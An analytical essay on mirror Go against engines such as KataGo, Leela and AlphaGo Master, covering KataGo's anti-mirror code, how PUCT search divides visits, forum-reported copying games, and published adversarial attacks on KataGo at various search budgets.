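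The networks are also old. Both victims come from the same KataGo training run, and the stronger one dates from 2022. KataGo's training has included positions from the ring attack since December of that year, but that is no particular reason to expect better or worse play against a copier. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the mirror test on newer networks, or with the program changed to rotate moves. Either test would be easy to run, since AlignmentResearch provides a script that runs each baseline program by name, and changing the mirror rule would take a few lines of code.

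A repeat should also settle what part was played by KataGo's anti-mirror logic, the hand-written code that steers the search when the opponent is copying. Wang and colleagues do not report results with and without it, and AlignmentResearch does not state whether it was on. At one visit there is no search to steer, so the occasional losses without search probably reflect the network alone in either case. With more visits, if the logic was on and recognised the program's reflections, Wu's code partly explains the results. If it was off, or if it only looks for rotations, the victims had only ordinary search.

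## KataGo's built-in response to copying

David Wu added code to KataGo in 2020 to deal with copying, and later helped Wang and colleagues explain why copying seldom works. Their explanation suggests that ordinary good play is mostly enough to counter it, though Wu apparently didn't expect it to be enough every time when he wrote the code.

### Why a long game works against the copier

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo as learning only from games against itself. Neither side in such a game has a reason to copy, because the copied move is only sometimes the best reply. This is presumably why mirror Go is typically missing from an engine's training.

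Players worried about this gap before KataGo had any code for it. In the forum discussion where jlt argued against copying, another participant took the bots' failure to copy as a sign that copying is bad, and Spight warned in reply that the bots may share a blind spot. Wu's account supports part of Spight's warning, since the positions are missing from the training data. That matters only if the network evaluates them badly, and a strong network handles many positions that were not in its training data.

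Wang and colleagues attributed the rarity of the copier's wins to the many chances a long game gives the engine to break the copy with an ordinary good move. As an invented example, suppose a game contains 60 positions in which a good move would break the copy, and the engine plays such a move 2 percent of the time, independently in each position. The copy then survives with probability 0.98^60, or about 30 percent. If the engine plays the breaking move 5 percent of the time, the probability is 0.95^60, or under 5 percent. A small increase in this rate compounds over the game, which is one way a modest amount of search could have a large effect.

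The calculation treats the engine's chances as independent, but a value network that underrates tengen in one symmetric position probably underrates it in the next one too. For the same average rate of good moves, a copier would therefore survive more often than the calculation suggests.

### What Wu added

The code first appeared in KataGo 1.5.0. In the release notes, *OpenCL FP16 Tensor Core Support*, Wu covered mirror Go in two sentences, in a list of smaller changes. He called the logic minor and added, "Nothing particularly robust or special, won't solve extreme cases, but hopefully fun." Users in the forum thread *KataGo V1.5* (2020) were comparing the new version with the old one by 3 August 2020, so the code predates the experiments of Wang and colleagues by about two years.

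In November 2021, in the thread *Mirror Go as white*, Wu replied to the player who had seen KataGo beat a copying White with a capturing race decided at tengen. He explained that KataGo has logic that "very gently nudges" it towards this kind of play. He said the logic pushes much more forcefully in harder cases, such as Black copying with reverse komi.

The score on a symmetric board explains why he would treat these cases differently. The table assumes area scoring and copying that continues until the end of the game.

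| Who copies | Komi | KataGo's result if the copy holds | What KataGo needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.5 to White | Loses by 6.5 as Black | Four more points, with tengen available |
| Black | 7.5 to White | Wins by 6.5 as White | Nothing |
| Black | 7.5 to Black | Loses by 8.5 as White | Five more points, with tengen already taken |
| White | 7.5 to Black | Wins by 8.5 as Black | Nothing |

In the first row, KataGo is only slightly behind the symmetric result, and it still has the one move that White cannot copy. In the third row, Black opened at tengen, which leaves White no unpaired point to play, so White has to win something by force around the centre.

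White also starts that game about 14 points behind, because a fair komi is roughly 7 points to White and here Black gets 7.5. By Morse's estimate of the handicap's value, this is around four-fifths of the head start Shin Jin-seo had when he beat KataGo. A loss to a copier under reverse komi therefore reflects much less badly on the engine than a loss at normal komi, although a mechanical copier is a weaker player than Shin.

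The comment beside the antiMirror setting in *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo's example configuration file, describes it as "Experimental logic to fight against mirror Go even with unfavorable komi." Users can turn the setting on or off, but the file has no option to change the strength of the nudge or the number of copied moves needed to trigger it.

### What a nudge can do to a search

Neither the configuration file nor Wu's post gives a formula for the nudge. The general form of the search does show where a nudge could act, and why a gentle one might matter. Written as a formula, the score by which an AlphaZero-style search picks the next move to examine has this form:

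score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average value estimate so far, P is its policy probability, and n is its number of visits. N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c is a constant. KataGo uses a more elaborate version, but the same trade-off applies.

Suppose White has copied every move, tengen is empty, and the policy network gives 50, 30 and 19.5 percent to three ordinary moves and 0.5 percent to tengen. If all four moves look equally good, the Q terms cancel and each visit goes to the move with the largest P / (1 + n). The first ordinary move stays ahead of tengen until it has had about 100 visits, the second until about 60, and the third until about 39. So tengen gets its first visit only after nearly 200 visits to the other moves. If a nudge raised tengen to 5 percent and scaled the other moves down to fit, tengen would get its first visit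 after 17.

A move with policy probability P gets its first visit after very roughly 1/P visits when nothing else distinguishes it. With a budget of four visits, which leaves three for continuations, tengen in this example would need a policy probability of just over 20 percent to be examined. The example configuration file sets a limit of 500 visits, at which even the neglected tengen would get two or three. That may still be too few, because a capturing race around the centre can take dozens of moves to finish, and until the search gets that far it relies on the value network's estimate of the race.

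A larger search budget doesn't help KataGo exploit an opponent who copies its moves. Suppose KataGo can choose a safe move that gives it a 50 percent chance of winning, or a trap that wins 70 percent of the time if the opponent copies it and 40 percent if the opponent finds the best answer. As an ordinary search grows, a larger share of its visits goes to the opponent's best answer, so its estimate for the trap approaches 40 percent and KataGo plays the safe move. Against a known copier, the trap is the better move whenever the chance of a copied reply is above one third.

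The numbers change if KataGo is already losing. Suppose the safe move wins 5 percent of the time, and the trap wins 70 percent when the opponent copies it and 2 percent otherwise. The trap is then worth playing if the chance of a copied reply exceeds about 4.4 percent. This would explain why Wu nudges gently in ordinary cases and hard under reverse komi, although he didn't give this reason. At normal komi a failed trap wastes a playable game. Under reverse komi KataGo loses if it does nothing, so it risks little by gambling on another copied move.

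A larger search should more often find moves that break the copy and are good whatever the opponent does next, such as taking tengen when it is the most valuable point on the board. But an ordinary search of any size will undervalue traps that work only against a copier, unless its estimate of the opponent's replies reflects the copying.

### Recognising a copier

Code that responds to copying has to decide when the opponent is copying. A single mirrored move doesn't show this, since White's reply at (4,16) to Black's opening at (16,4) is a perfect copy but also an ordinary opening move. Reacting to it would distort normal games, but waiting too long would use up the moves in which KataGo could still shape the centre, and a good refutation may need a lot of preparation.

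Since version 1.9, KataGo has also searched only one of each set of equivalent moves when the board is symmetric, which saves visits in the first few moves. This doesn't help against copying, because rotating a copied position puts Black stones where the White ones were, so two opposite points are not equivalent moves for the same player. KataGo still has to search both halves of the board.

The code probably looks for rotations, since Wu described it in a discussion of classical mirror Go that focused on tengen. If so, it would hardly have reacted to the hand-written program that Wang and colleagues tested, because that program's replies match a rotation only on the two diagonals. Wu's code is therefore unlikely to be the reason the program stopped winning once KataGo searched a little, whatever the setting was in those games.

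### On in play, off in analysis

KataGo can respond differently to the same copied game depending on how another program requests its moves. By default, it applies the anti-mirror logic when it plays through GTP, the text protocol Go programs usually use to communicate with engines, and leaves it off when it analyses. GTP has a command that makes the engine choose and play a move, but a program can instead request a running analysis of the board and play the highest-ranked move. Wu gave the interactive mode of Lizzie, a graphical program for studying games, as an example of the second method.

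Wu's reason was that the nudging biases the reported win rates "in various messy ways". In the trap example, for instance, a search that gave equal weight to the copied reply and the best reply would report a 55 percent chance of winning for a move that is worth 40 percent against good play. This might be a fair estimate against a copier, but somebody studying a position wants to know what happens against the best reply. KataGo's adjustment for handicap games, which makes the engine play more safely or more aggressively depending on which side is supposed to be stronger, also doesn't affect analysis by default.

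According to the example file, the modes also differ in how they use earlier moves. In play, those moves can influence the policy network's suggestions. In analysis, KataGo tries by default to remove that influence, in case the moves were odd or meaningless. This could matter against a copier, because a network that sees the recent moves could in principle detect that the opponent is copying, though self-play gives it little reason to learn this.

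A player's report of beating KataGo by copying is hard to interpret without knowing how the program obtained its moves. Wu suspected that a few applications use KataGo's analysis for play, and in those a copier faces the engine without its anti-mirror code. Users can turn that code on in the configuration file, but many will not know the setting exists.

KaTrain, a program for practising against KataGo, gets its moves through analysis queries. Ordinary queries leave the anti-mirror logic off, which is presumably why KaTrain needed a separate opponent, AntiMirror, to use it. KaTrain's *1.10 KataGo upgrade, Improved pondering, Anti mirror AI* introduced this opponent and upgraded the bundled engine to KataGo 1.10.0. The release notes describe the mode as being for "beating players who play mirror go", which is a stronger claim than Wu made.

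### Five years with one recorded improvement

Wu wrote in the thread in November 2021 that the logic was a bit better in version 1.10, then the latest release. That version's release notes list the anti-mirror logic as "slightly improved" among the minor features. The other entries on the same page of release notes, which covers versions 1.6.1 to 1.12.0, do not mention mirror Go.

The option stayed in the configuration file after a clean-up in version 1.12. In May 2024, *gtp_example.cfg* still listed it as "experimental" and on by default in play. KataGo's later release notes, up to those for version 1.16.5 (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, May 2026), record no removal or change to the logic. The code is therefore probably still in KataGo, close to its 2021 form, though KaTrain has since moved to KataGo 1.18.1, a later version than these notes cover.

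If so, Wu tuned the nudges for networks that are now about five years old. Newer networks may need less help against a copier, in which case a nudge towards the centre could slightly weaken their play in the games where it triggers. Or they may still have the same weakness, since stronger self-play doesn't add opponents that copy.

### No published measurement

In KataGo's release notes, Wu often estimates how much a change affects the program's strength. The estimated gain was 20 to 50 Elo from a correction to value estimates in version 1.8, around 75 from the search changes in version 1.9, and nearly 100 on some hardware from a later method that merges move sequences leading to the same position. The two entries on mirror Go include no figures.

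Part of the reason may be that the usual way of measuring strength can't detect this change. Elo figures come from matches between engines, and two ordinary engines don't copy each other, so the logic would almost never switch on. The same problem applies to the 40-game match in *KataGo V1.5*, in which a user played version 1.5.0 against version 1.4.5 with the same network and one second per move. The new version won 22 to 18, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 70 percent for its win rate, too wide to show which version is stronger even in ordinary play. The user doubted that the test was very meaningful.

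Measuring the effect would take a copying opponent and two runs, one with antiMirror on and one with it off. KataGo accepts changes to its settings on the command line, so the engine would need no new code. The example file also recommends turning off some speed-ups in controlled matches. One of these, on by default, cuts the search to 40 percent of normal when KataGo estimates its winning chances at above 95 percent, so a 500-visit budget would fall to 200. Detecting a drop in the copier's win rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would require about 280 games with each setting, which takes little compute at low visits.

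Elom0, another player in the thread *Mirror Go as white*, similarly proposed removing both the nudges and the help with ladders, then judging how close an AI is to perfect play by how well it handles mirroring after self-play alone. That seems like a poor test of perfect play, since it involves only one strange opponent. Turning off the nudges would, however, show how far training and search get without help.

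### What the fix is evidence of

Wu knows KataGo's weaknesses better than almost anyone, and he added special handling for copiers. This is reasonable evidence that ordinary search did not handle them as well as he wanted. The evidence applies to fairly large search budgets, because users seldom run KataGo at one or four visits. The example file uses 500 visits, which is 125 times the budget at which the reflecting program in Wang and colleagues' test stopped being a threat.

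KataGo's special rule for mirror Go doesn't really conflict with that test. The program in the test copied badly, at a komi of 6.5, and never chose when to stop copying. Wu had classical copying in mind, including games in which the komi favours the copier. But the test doesn't prove that a little search is enough to defeat mirror Go, since Wu, KataGo's developer, kept the rule for much larger search budgets.

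The code does not show how often KataGo lost to copiers before the change. A developer might write the same few lines for a failure in one game out of three or one in a thousand. Wu might also have written them without any losses in mind, because people enjoy trying mirror Go against a strong engine and a good reply makes for a better game. The phrase "Hopefully fun" fits that reading quite well. The much stronger push under reverse komi fits it less well, and suggests that KataGo was not finding a way to win by itself, at least in those games.

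Wu's warning that the code wouldn't solve extreme cases is probably the most informative part of his account, because developers have little reason to undersell their own features. He evidently expected some copied games to remain difficult for KataGo even with the search and the nudges. The warning dates from the first version in 2020, so it may overstate the difficulty after the improvement in version 1.10.

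### Other repairs by hand

The anti-mirror code changes KataGo's play without changing its network, whereas the ladder outcomes and liberty counts that Wu supplies as inputs improve the network's judgement in every position. Wu used both approaches on Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a very complicated corner opening that KataGo's networks played poorly. In March 2020 he added an option that makes KataGo avoid the opening. In June he released KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, which he had trained partly on self-play games starting from human and other outside positions, including positions from this opening. Against the ring attack he again used training, with hand-written positions, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

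Between 5 and 10 percent of the training data for the June 2020 networks came from outside positions, and Wu warned that these networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones in pure self-play. He guessed that they had to "spend effort" on shapes that seldom came up in games against themselves. A rule that acts only when an opponent copies has almost no effect on other games, so it is an attractive way to handle a rare opponent.

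Starting self-play games from copied positions would also be an awkward fit for mirror Go. Both sides would immediately return to playing the best moves they could find, and the copying would usually end within a move or two. The network would practice judging symmetric positions and might learn to value tengen more accurately, but it wouldn't meet an opponent who keeps copying unless somebody put one into the training games.

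## Recorded games in which engines faced a copying opponent

Only a few public games between an engine and a copier come with a game record or a named witness. A professional played one of them, against a version of AlphaGo called Master. Amateurs played the others and described them on Life in 19x19, an English-language Go forum. Nobody reported how many visits the engine used in these games, so they can't be matched to the search budgets that Wang and colleagues used.

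| Copier | Engine and time | Komi | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan, as Black (January 2017) | AlphaGo Master, fast game | 6.5 to White | Engine won by resignation after 118 moves | Full record, in several databases |
| Amateur, 6 kyu, as Black (December 2018) | Leela, "standard" time | 0.5 to Black | Copier won | Posted by the player |
| Same amateur, as White (December 2018) | Presumably Leela, time not given | "Standard" | Not given | Posted by the player |
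| jlt, as White (November 2019) | Leela Zero, time not given | Not given | Engine took tengen and the copier stopped | Posted by the player |
| Tryss, 2 kyu, presumably as White (November 2019) | KataGo, time not given | Not given | Copying lasted until tengen | Posted by the player |
| dhu163, 4 dan on KGS, as White (by November 2021) | KataGo, time not given | Not given | Level for a long time, then the engine won a huge capturing race | Description only |

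### A professional copies AlphaGo Master

Master was an improved version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested anonymously on two Asian Go servers around New Year 2017. It won all 60 games, most of them against strong professionals. Chou, a Taiwanese player whose name Chinese sources write as Zhou Junxun, played game 51 on the morning of 4 January. Dou (2017) reported in *Is AlphaGo the Master?* that Chou tried "Symmetry Go" and said after the game that Master's superb opening had thwarted the plan.

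The basic facts of the game are well established. *The Master Files*, a forum thread where Go players collected and cleaned up the records of all 60 Master games, lists Chou as Black, a komi of 6.5 and a win for White by resignation after 118 moves. *AlphaGo*, an online collection of the program's games, has the same length and result, and Go4Go, a database of professional games, has the same colours and winner. Chou is listed under his own name, whereas the identities of some of Master's other opponents are guesses.

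It is less clear how the symmetry broke. A Black copier normally opens at tengen, but Dou doesn't describe the moves or say when Chou stopped copying. The full record can be downloaded from the *AlphaGo* collection. If Chou had copied to the end, he would have lost by roughly the komi of 6.5 points. Professionals don't usually resign over a margin that small with most of the endgame still to come, so the position had probably become lopsided by move 118.

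Chou's remark about the opening could mean that Master played moves whose copies were bad for Black, which would have forced Chou to deviate early. It could also mean that Master played well on both sides of the board and never gave Chou a good moment to stop copying, which a Black copier needs at normal komi.

The game was also short. Only two of Master's 60 games had fewer moves, and the median was 172. A forum member ran an older program, Many Faces of Go, over all 60 and found only one game, not Chou's, that stayed near even for a very long time. The member warned that the program was too weak for its evaluations to be fully trusted. Still, neither the game's length nor the program's evaluations suggest that copying delayed Master for long.

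DeepMind did not publish Master's visits per move in these games. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, calling them "unofficial online games at fast time controls". A comment in *The Master Files* gives 30 seconds per move for a game Master played the same afternoon. Master ran on a machine with four of Google's specialised AI chips, so it must have searched far more than the four positions per move at which the hand-written copying program stopped winning.

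Chou's loss is very weak evidence that heavy search defeats copying. Master beat everyone it played, including Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, so Chou would almost certainly have lost with any strategy. The game mainly shows that a strong professional did not find a new weakness in the engine by copying.

### A 6-kyu player beats the older Leela

In *vengance* (December 2018), phillip1882, a 6-kyu amateur, reported beating Leela, which was "supposed to be a 9 dan computer", by copying it. Uberdude, a British 4-dan, asked which Leela it was and what the time settings, hardware and number of playouts (roughly the same as visits) were. Four days after the first post, phillip1882 attached the game record and said that the opponent was the older Leela, not the better-known Leela Zero, that the time settings were "standard", and that Black had a komi of half a point. phillip1882 did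 not answer the questions about hardware or playouts.

Uberdude called this "a cheap win". Leela would have won the same game as White with normal komi, and Black only had to keep the board symmetric. Uberdude mentioned an opponent on the KGS server who also copies as Black but gives White half a point. That is annoying at ten seconds a move, but White can still win by half a point by making tengen worthless.

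Leela didn't have this fallback. With the half point going to Black, Black wins a symmetric game even if tengen is worth nothing, so Leela had to gain something by force. The missing komi put it only about seven points behind a normal game, and an engine anywhere near 9 dan should make that up very easily against a 6-kyu player. The loss therefore looks like a real failure by the engine, though it is little evidence of phillip1882's skill. Uberdude agreed in the reply that Leela evidently couldn't "think outside the box" and find a way to break the mirror, as a strong human could.

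The loss may have another explanation. Some value networks of that period were trained on games at a single komi and misjudged positions at any other. Uberdude assumed that this didn't apply to the older Leela, because it relied on tree search instead of a value network. If that assumption was wrong, Leela may have evaluated itself as comfortably ahead on komi throughout, so its search would have had little to gain from breaking the symmetry. The loss would then be mostly a scoring error, and copying a convenient way to exploit it.

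A few hours after Uberdude's reply, phillip1882 posted a second game, this time as White with standard komi. A win in this game would be much more interesting, because Uberdude's objection would no longer apply. The post doesn't name the winner, and nobody in the thread commented on the game, but posting it so soon after the criticism suggests that phillip1882 had won again.

### Leela Zero and KataGo take tengen

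Two more games come from the November 2019 discussion in which Spight and jlt disagreed about whether copying is a good strategy. In the first, jlt copied Leela Zero, a volunteer project that recreated DeepMind's self-play method. Leela Zero eventually took tengen, which also let it capture a stone, and jlt stopped there. Tryss, a 2-kyu player, then posted a similar game against KataGo, with copying "until the Tengen is played". Neither poster says whether play continued or what happened afterwards.

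Tryss's game predates KataGo's anti-mirror logic, so the engine had only its network and ordinary search. If KataGo took tengen, as the wording suggests, it found the basic answer to a copying White at least once without special code.

The players disagreed about when the copying started to hurt. jlt posted a graph of Black's estimated chance of winning and described it as rising steadily, which would mean that each copied move slightly reduced White's chances. Another participant, jann, who seems to have run a separate analysis, saw White at a constant 53 to 54 percent through the opening and early game, with a change only in the last dozen or so moves. On that reading, White kept the small edge that comes with komi, and copying did no noticeable harm until the fight reached the centre. They may have used different networks or numbers of visits, and neither gives the settings.

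If jann is right, the engine may not have planned the refutation far ahead. It played good moves, the game drifted towards a fight in the middle, and the evaluation changed once the value of tengen was within the search's reach. An ordinary search that doesn't account for the opponent's copying would be expected to behave this way, but this is one person's reading of one game.

Both games tested only mechanical copying, and another participant, Bki, objected that serious copiers break the symmetry themselves. Spight drew a similar lesson from the games and suggested two rules for White. White could copy until Black plays on the seventh line from the edge or higher, which is within three lines of the centre, or copy until about move 50, which might be early enough that Black can't yet gain much around tengen. Nobody in the thread tried either rule against an engine.

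### A long, level game against KataGo

The most detailed description of an engine beating a copier is *Mirror Go as white* (November 2021), in which the British amateur dhu163 reported on playing White and copying KataGo's moves. The game typically stays even "for a very long time" while KataGo builds up a capturing race worth about 100 points. KataGo then settles the race by playing at tengen, which links several of its diagonally placed stones into a group with one eye, while White's group has none.

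An eye is a big advantage in this kind of race. The two groups usually share some liberties, and these effectively count only for the group with the eye. The other side has to fill them before it can play in the eye, and filling them also removes its own liberties. A single stone at tengen can therefore decide a race that was exactly balanced a move earlier, by the same mechanism as in the small worked capture at the centre but on a far larger scale.

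dhu163 thought a human playing Black would find this very hard to imitate, because every move has to be accurate while the race is being set up. This is a real difference between the ways engines and people refute copying. The standard human traps, such as a pair of ladders that meet in the middle, are short enough to memorise. KataGo seems to win by steering a whole-board fight, which takes much more reading but doesn't require a move that would be bad if White stopped copying.

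In May 2022 dhu163 added advice for copiers to the post, saying that fights in the corners are fine but White should avoid fights that spiral into the centre. A board with many weak groups seems to favour White, provided they all settle just before the fighting gets there. dhu163 doesn't report beating KataGo this way, but the advice shows how a thoughtful copier would adapt, by working out where the engine gets its advantage and keeping the game away from it.

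The post gives neither a game record nor the engine's settings. KataGo's anti-mirror logic, which nudges the engine towards this kind of play, may have been on. That might explain why KataGo appeared to prepare its refutation in 2021, whereas in jann's account of the 2019 game Leela Zero seemed to find tengen late. But KataGo's networks had also become much stronger by then. The 2021 game may also have ended at tengen by chance, without any preparation by KataGo.

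### What a handful of posted games can support

The one clear loss to a copier came when Black copied with komi in Black's favour. In that setting, a symmetric board wins for the copier and the engine has no unpaired move left. In the games where White copied and an account describes how the copying ended, a move at tengen broke the symmetry. This fits the geometry, since tengen is the only point with no mirror image. Three separate accounts covering two engines agree on this, which is a little reassuring. The standard trap, the head-on ladder, does not appear in any of them.

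The recorded games can't show how often engines lose to copiers, because players who beat a strong engine have more reason to post the game than players who lose. Suppose that winners are ten times as likely to post as losers, and that an engine loses 5 percent of its games against copiers. It would lose about 34 percent of the posted games. If the true figure were 1 percent, it would lose about 9 percent of them. We can't estimate the true rate because there are so few games and we don't know how many people tried copying without posting the result.

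The bias affects these games differently. phillip1882 posted a game to celebrate winning it, which is the usual form of the bias. jlt posted a game to argue that copying is bad, so it was more likely to appear if the engine did well. Only Chou's game avoids both problems, because the collectors kept all 60 of Master's games regardless of what happened in them. However, it is a single game against an opponent that never lost.

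The forum posts don't give the engines' settings or hardware, which is probably the bigger obstacle to studying the effect of search. Leela could run a hundred times as many playouts on a good graphics card as on an old laptop, so the older Leela may have lost with very few playouts or with a fairly large number.

The posted records could still be used to test how search affects play against a copying opponent. Someone could load jlt's or Tryss's game into a current version of KataGo, turn off the anti-mirror logic, and search the position just before the engine took tengen. Running the search with 1, 4, 50, 500 and 5,000 visits would show how much search KataGo needs before it prefers tengen. Repeating this from earlier positions would show how many moves in advance the search finds tengen. phillip1882's first game would be a harder test, since White has to find a forced win and can't play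 at tengen. The experiment would take an afternoon on a home computer and would provide better evidence about copying and search than more forum reports of wins.

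## Why search stops some exploits and not others

Whether more visits would have changed the posted games depends on how well search corrects a mistaken first choice of move. Searching a few dozen positions is enough to stop some exploits, but against another, KataGo has chosen the losing move even after a billion visits. The rule that directs the search explains much of this difference, and it also shows what an ordinary search can do against Mirror Go.

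### The rule that directs the search

AlphaZero-style engines use a rule called PUCT (predictor upper confidence bound for trees) to decide which move to follow at each fork. The example of the neglected tengen move used a shortened form of it. Wang and colleagues give the full version. In slightly lighter notation, a search that has reached position x goes on to the next position c with the highest

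score(c) = V(c) + α × P(c) × √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c)).

- V(c) is the average of the value estimates for c and for every position the search has added below it, from the engine's point of view. If the game is over at c, V(c) is the actual result.
- P(c) is the probability that the policy network gives to the move from x to c.
- S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of visits to x and c so far.
- α is a constant that sets the size of the bonus for moves that the policy favours and the search has hardly tried.

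An unvisited position has no average yet, so KataGo gives it the average of the position before it, V(x), minus β × √(the total policy probability of the moves already tried at x), where β is another constant. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts the bonus from V(c) instead of adding it and follows the move with the lowest result. When the search budget runs out, the engine plays each move with a probability proportional to S(c)^(1/τ). If the temperature τ is low, it nearly always plays the most-visited move.

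### How extra visits overturn a bad first choice

Suppose an engine is choosing between two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A 90 percent and B 10 percent, so without search the engine plays A. But the value network estimates the engine's winning chances at 40 percent in every position after A and 60 percent in every position after B, compared with 50 percent in the current position. Let α be 1 and β be 0, and assume search tries A first, since the moves are tied at the first step, when neither has a bonus.

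The first eight continuations go to A, by which point A's score has fallen to 0.40 + 0.9 × √8 / 9, or 0.683. B is still unvisited, so it starts from the average of everything seen so far, 0.411, and scores 0.411 + 0.1 × √8, or 0.694. The ninth continuation therefore goes to B, whose average rises to 0.60, and visits start to shift toward B.

| Continuations examined | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
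|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no search) | 0 | 0 | A |
| 3 (four visits in all) | 3 | 0 | A |
| 15 | 11 | 4 | A |
| 60 | About 30 | About 30 | Either |
| 600 | About 107 | About 493 | B |

The crossover point depends heavily on how much better B is, because the number of continuations B needs to catch up grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap. If the estimates were 49 and 51 percent, B would need about 6,400 continuations. If they were 30 and 70 percent, it would need fewer than 20. Search therefore corrects blunders quickly but takes much longer to separate moves of nearly equal value.

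The example also assumes that the value network evaluates B correctly. If it wrongly rated A above B, the extra visits would only reinforce the engine's choice of A.

### Limits that a bigger budget doesn't remove

PUCT uses the engine's own networks for both players. On the opponent's turns, the engine's policy determines which replies the search examines early, and its value estimates determine which look dangerous. This works well against an opponent who plays roughly like the engine. But a punishing reply with a policy probability of 0.1 percent would typically go unexamined until the position had about 1,000 visits, just as the neglected tengen move went unexamined for nearly 200. An engine with 500 visits per move would probably never examine the reply.

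An attacker can avoid this problem by searching with the victim's policy network on the victim's turns. Wang and colleagues' attack programs do this with a modified search called adversarial MCTS. Their search therefore predicts the victim's replies fairly well, while the victim's search models the attacker as playing like the victim.

The other limit is the value network, which evaluates every unfinished position the search adds. Extra visits can correct a bad estimate only if they reach the end of the game or positions the network evaluates correctly. Even then the correction can be slow because V(c) is an average. If 950 positions below a losing move wrongly show a 99 percent chance of winning and 50 correctly show 1 percent, the move's average is still 94 percent. The search shifts its visits towards the replies that look bad for the engine, so the average eventually falls, but the visits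 may run out before then.

### The same reasoning applied to copying

If White copies every move at a komi of 6.5, an engine playing Black loses the symmetric game by only 5.5 points, and for most of the game it still has time to make up the deficit. Its value estimates therefore probably stay near even and differ little between moves that break the copy and moves that don't. As the example with A and B showed, it can take thousands of visits for a small difference in value to override the policy's preference.

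An ordinary search also does not assume that the opponent will keep copying. If a trap at the centre needs ten copied replies in a row, and the search gives each one a fifth of the visits at that position, about one visit in ten million would reach the end of the trap. The true share would be smaller, because the search gives fewer visits to replies that go badly for the opponent.

Copying is only one of White's possible replies, so a Black move that is good against the best reply is at least as good against the copy. The engine misses traps that work only against a copying opponent, but it can still win with a good move that happens to break the symmetry.

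A capturing race around the centre makes the right move easier to find. When the race is about to be decided, that move might raise Black's estimated chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent, a difference large enough to detect with very little search. This fits jann's reading of the 2019 game against Leela Zero, in which the evaluation changed only near the end.

The engine can still lose if no such moment arises, or if the value network misjudges a race between groups that meet at tengen.

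Only part of this argument rests on tests. The points about how the search divides its visits follow from PUCT, as long as KataGo's hand-written adjustments are off. The claim that copied positions look nearly even is mostly inference, and the two forum analyses of such games disagree about it. Wang and colleagues suggested that ordinary good moves eventually break the copy, but they did not count how often this happened or check whether the search had found the move.

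### Exploits measured at different search budgets

The trained attacks have much better data. Wang and colleagues examined 250 games in which the pass attack, which exploits KataGo's early passing, played against Latest without search. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them. After its last move, Latest estimated that it would win by an average of 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the scores of the same games accurately, so the mistake isn't an unavoidable limit of neural networks.

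Against Latest at eight visits, the pass attack wins 15 percent of games if the attacker assumes that the victim doesn't search, and 88 percent if it reruns the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns. Rerunning the search multiplies the attacker's computation by the victim's number of visits. Even with this method, the win rate falls to 8 percent when the victim uses 16 visits, and the attack fails at 32 or more.

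The ring attack, which the researchers call the cyclic attack, wins 100 percent of games against Latest-def without search and still wins most games when Latest searches 10 million positions per move.

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues attacked a different engine, a replica of AlphaZero. They trained a program to find the best response to the replica, using the replica's policy network to predict its moves. When trained directly against a replica that ran 800 simulations per move (roughly 800 visits), the program won about 20 percent of games against one version and 40 percent against another. The version that lost more often to the program was stronger in ordinary play, winning about 77 percent of games between the two versions, so an engine's strength doesn't show how exploitable it is.

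The attacker did much better when Timbers and colleagues started it against a victim with one simulation and raised the number in steps to 800. Their text gives the result as "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the graph as 90 percent without search and 65 percent at 800, and the table follows that reading. They estimated that the victim's strength at 800 visits was between the world's top 300 and slightly superhuman.

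Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, discovered the gift attack while testing newer versions of KataGo. The attacker arranges the board so that KataGo offers two stones for capture in order to recapture one. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. The input to KataGo's network includes the moves that superko forbids. The exchange wouldn't benefit KataGo even without that rule, and a human would not offer the stones.

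| Attack | Victim | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Latest | 1 | 99.9% |
| Pass, attacker assumes no search | Latest | 8 | 15% |
| Pass, attacker simulates the search | Latest | 8 | 88% |
| Pass | Latest | 32 or more | Attack fails |
| Ring | Latest-def | 1 | 100% |
| Ring | Latest-def | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring | Latest | 1 million | 82% |
| Ring | Latest | 10 million | 72% |
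| Trained best response | AlphaZero replica | 1 | About 90% |
| Trained best response | AlphaZero replica | 800 | About 65% |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |

The 82 and 72 percent figures come from 50 games each, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the 72 percent figure runs from about 58 to 83 percent. To finish in reasonable time, both victims also ran many search threads in parallel, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. The 10-million-visit victim was therefore somewhat weaker than it would have been running the same search on a single thread.

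Tseng and colleagues report that the gift attack loses effectiveness faster than ring attacks do as the visit count rises. They still rate it as a serious flaw at 512 visits, because they estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman at 64 visits or more.

The attacks also took different amounts of compute to train. The pass attack took about 20 days on a single V100 graphics card, the ring attack about 2,200, and the gift attack about 1,900, including the earlier attack it started from. If the pass attack had been trained against a searching victim with as much compute as the other two, it might have kept working through a few more doublings of the victim's visits. Giving the pass attacker more search against an eight-visit victim didn't help.

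### Why the ring error survives a large search

A very shallow search can expose a premature pass, because two passes end the game. The ring attack depends on an estimate that stays wrong through many moves.

The attacker places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a large group that connects back to itself in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its winning chances above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. If the search looks three moves past the fatal mistake, the value network usually evaluates those positions as wins for KataGo too, so most of the extra visits reinforce the error.

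Wang and colleagues report Wu's explanation that information about a group's liberties spreads through the network from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information can travel around it and return as if it were new, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe.

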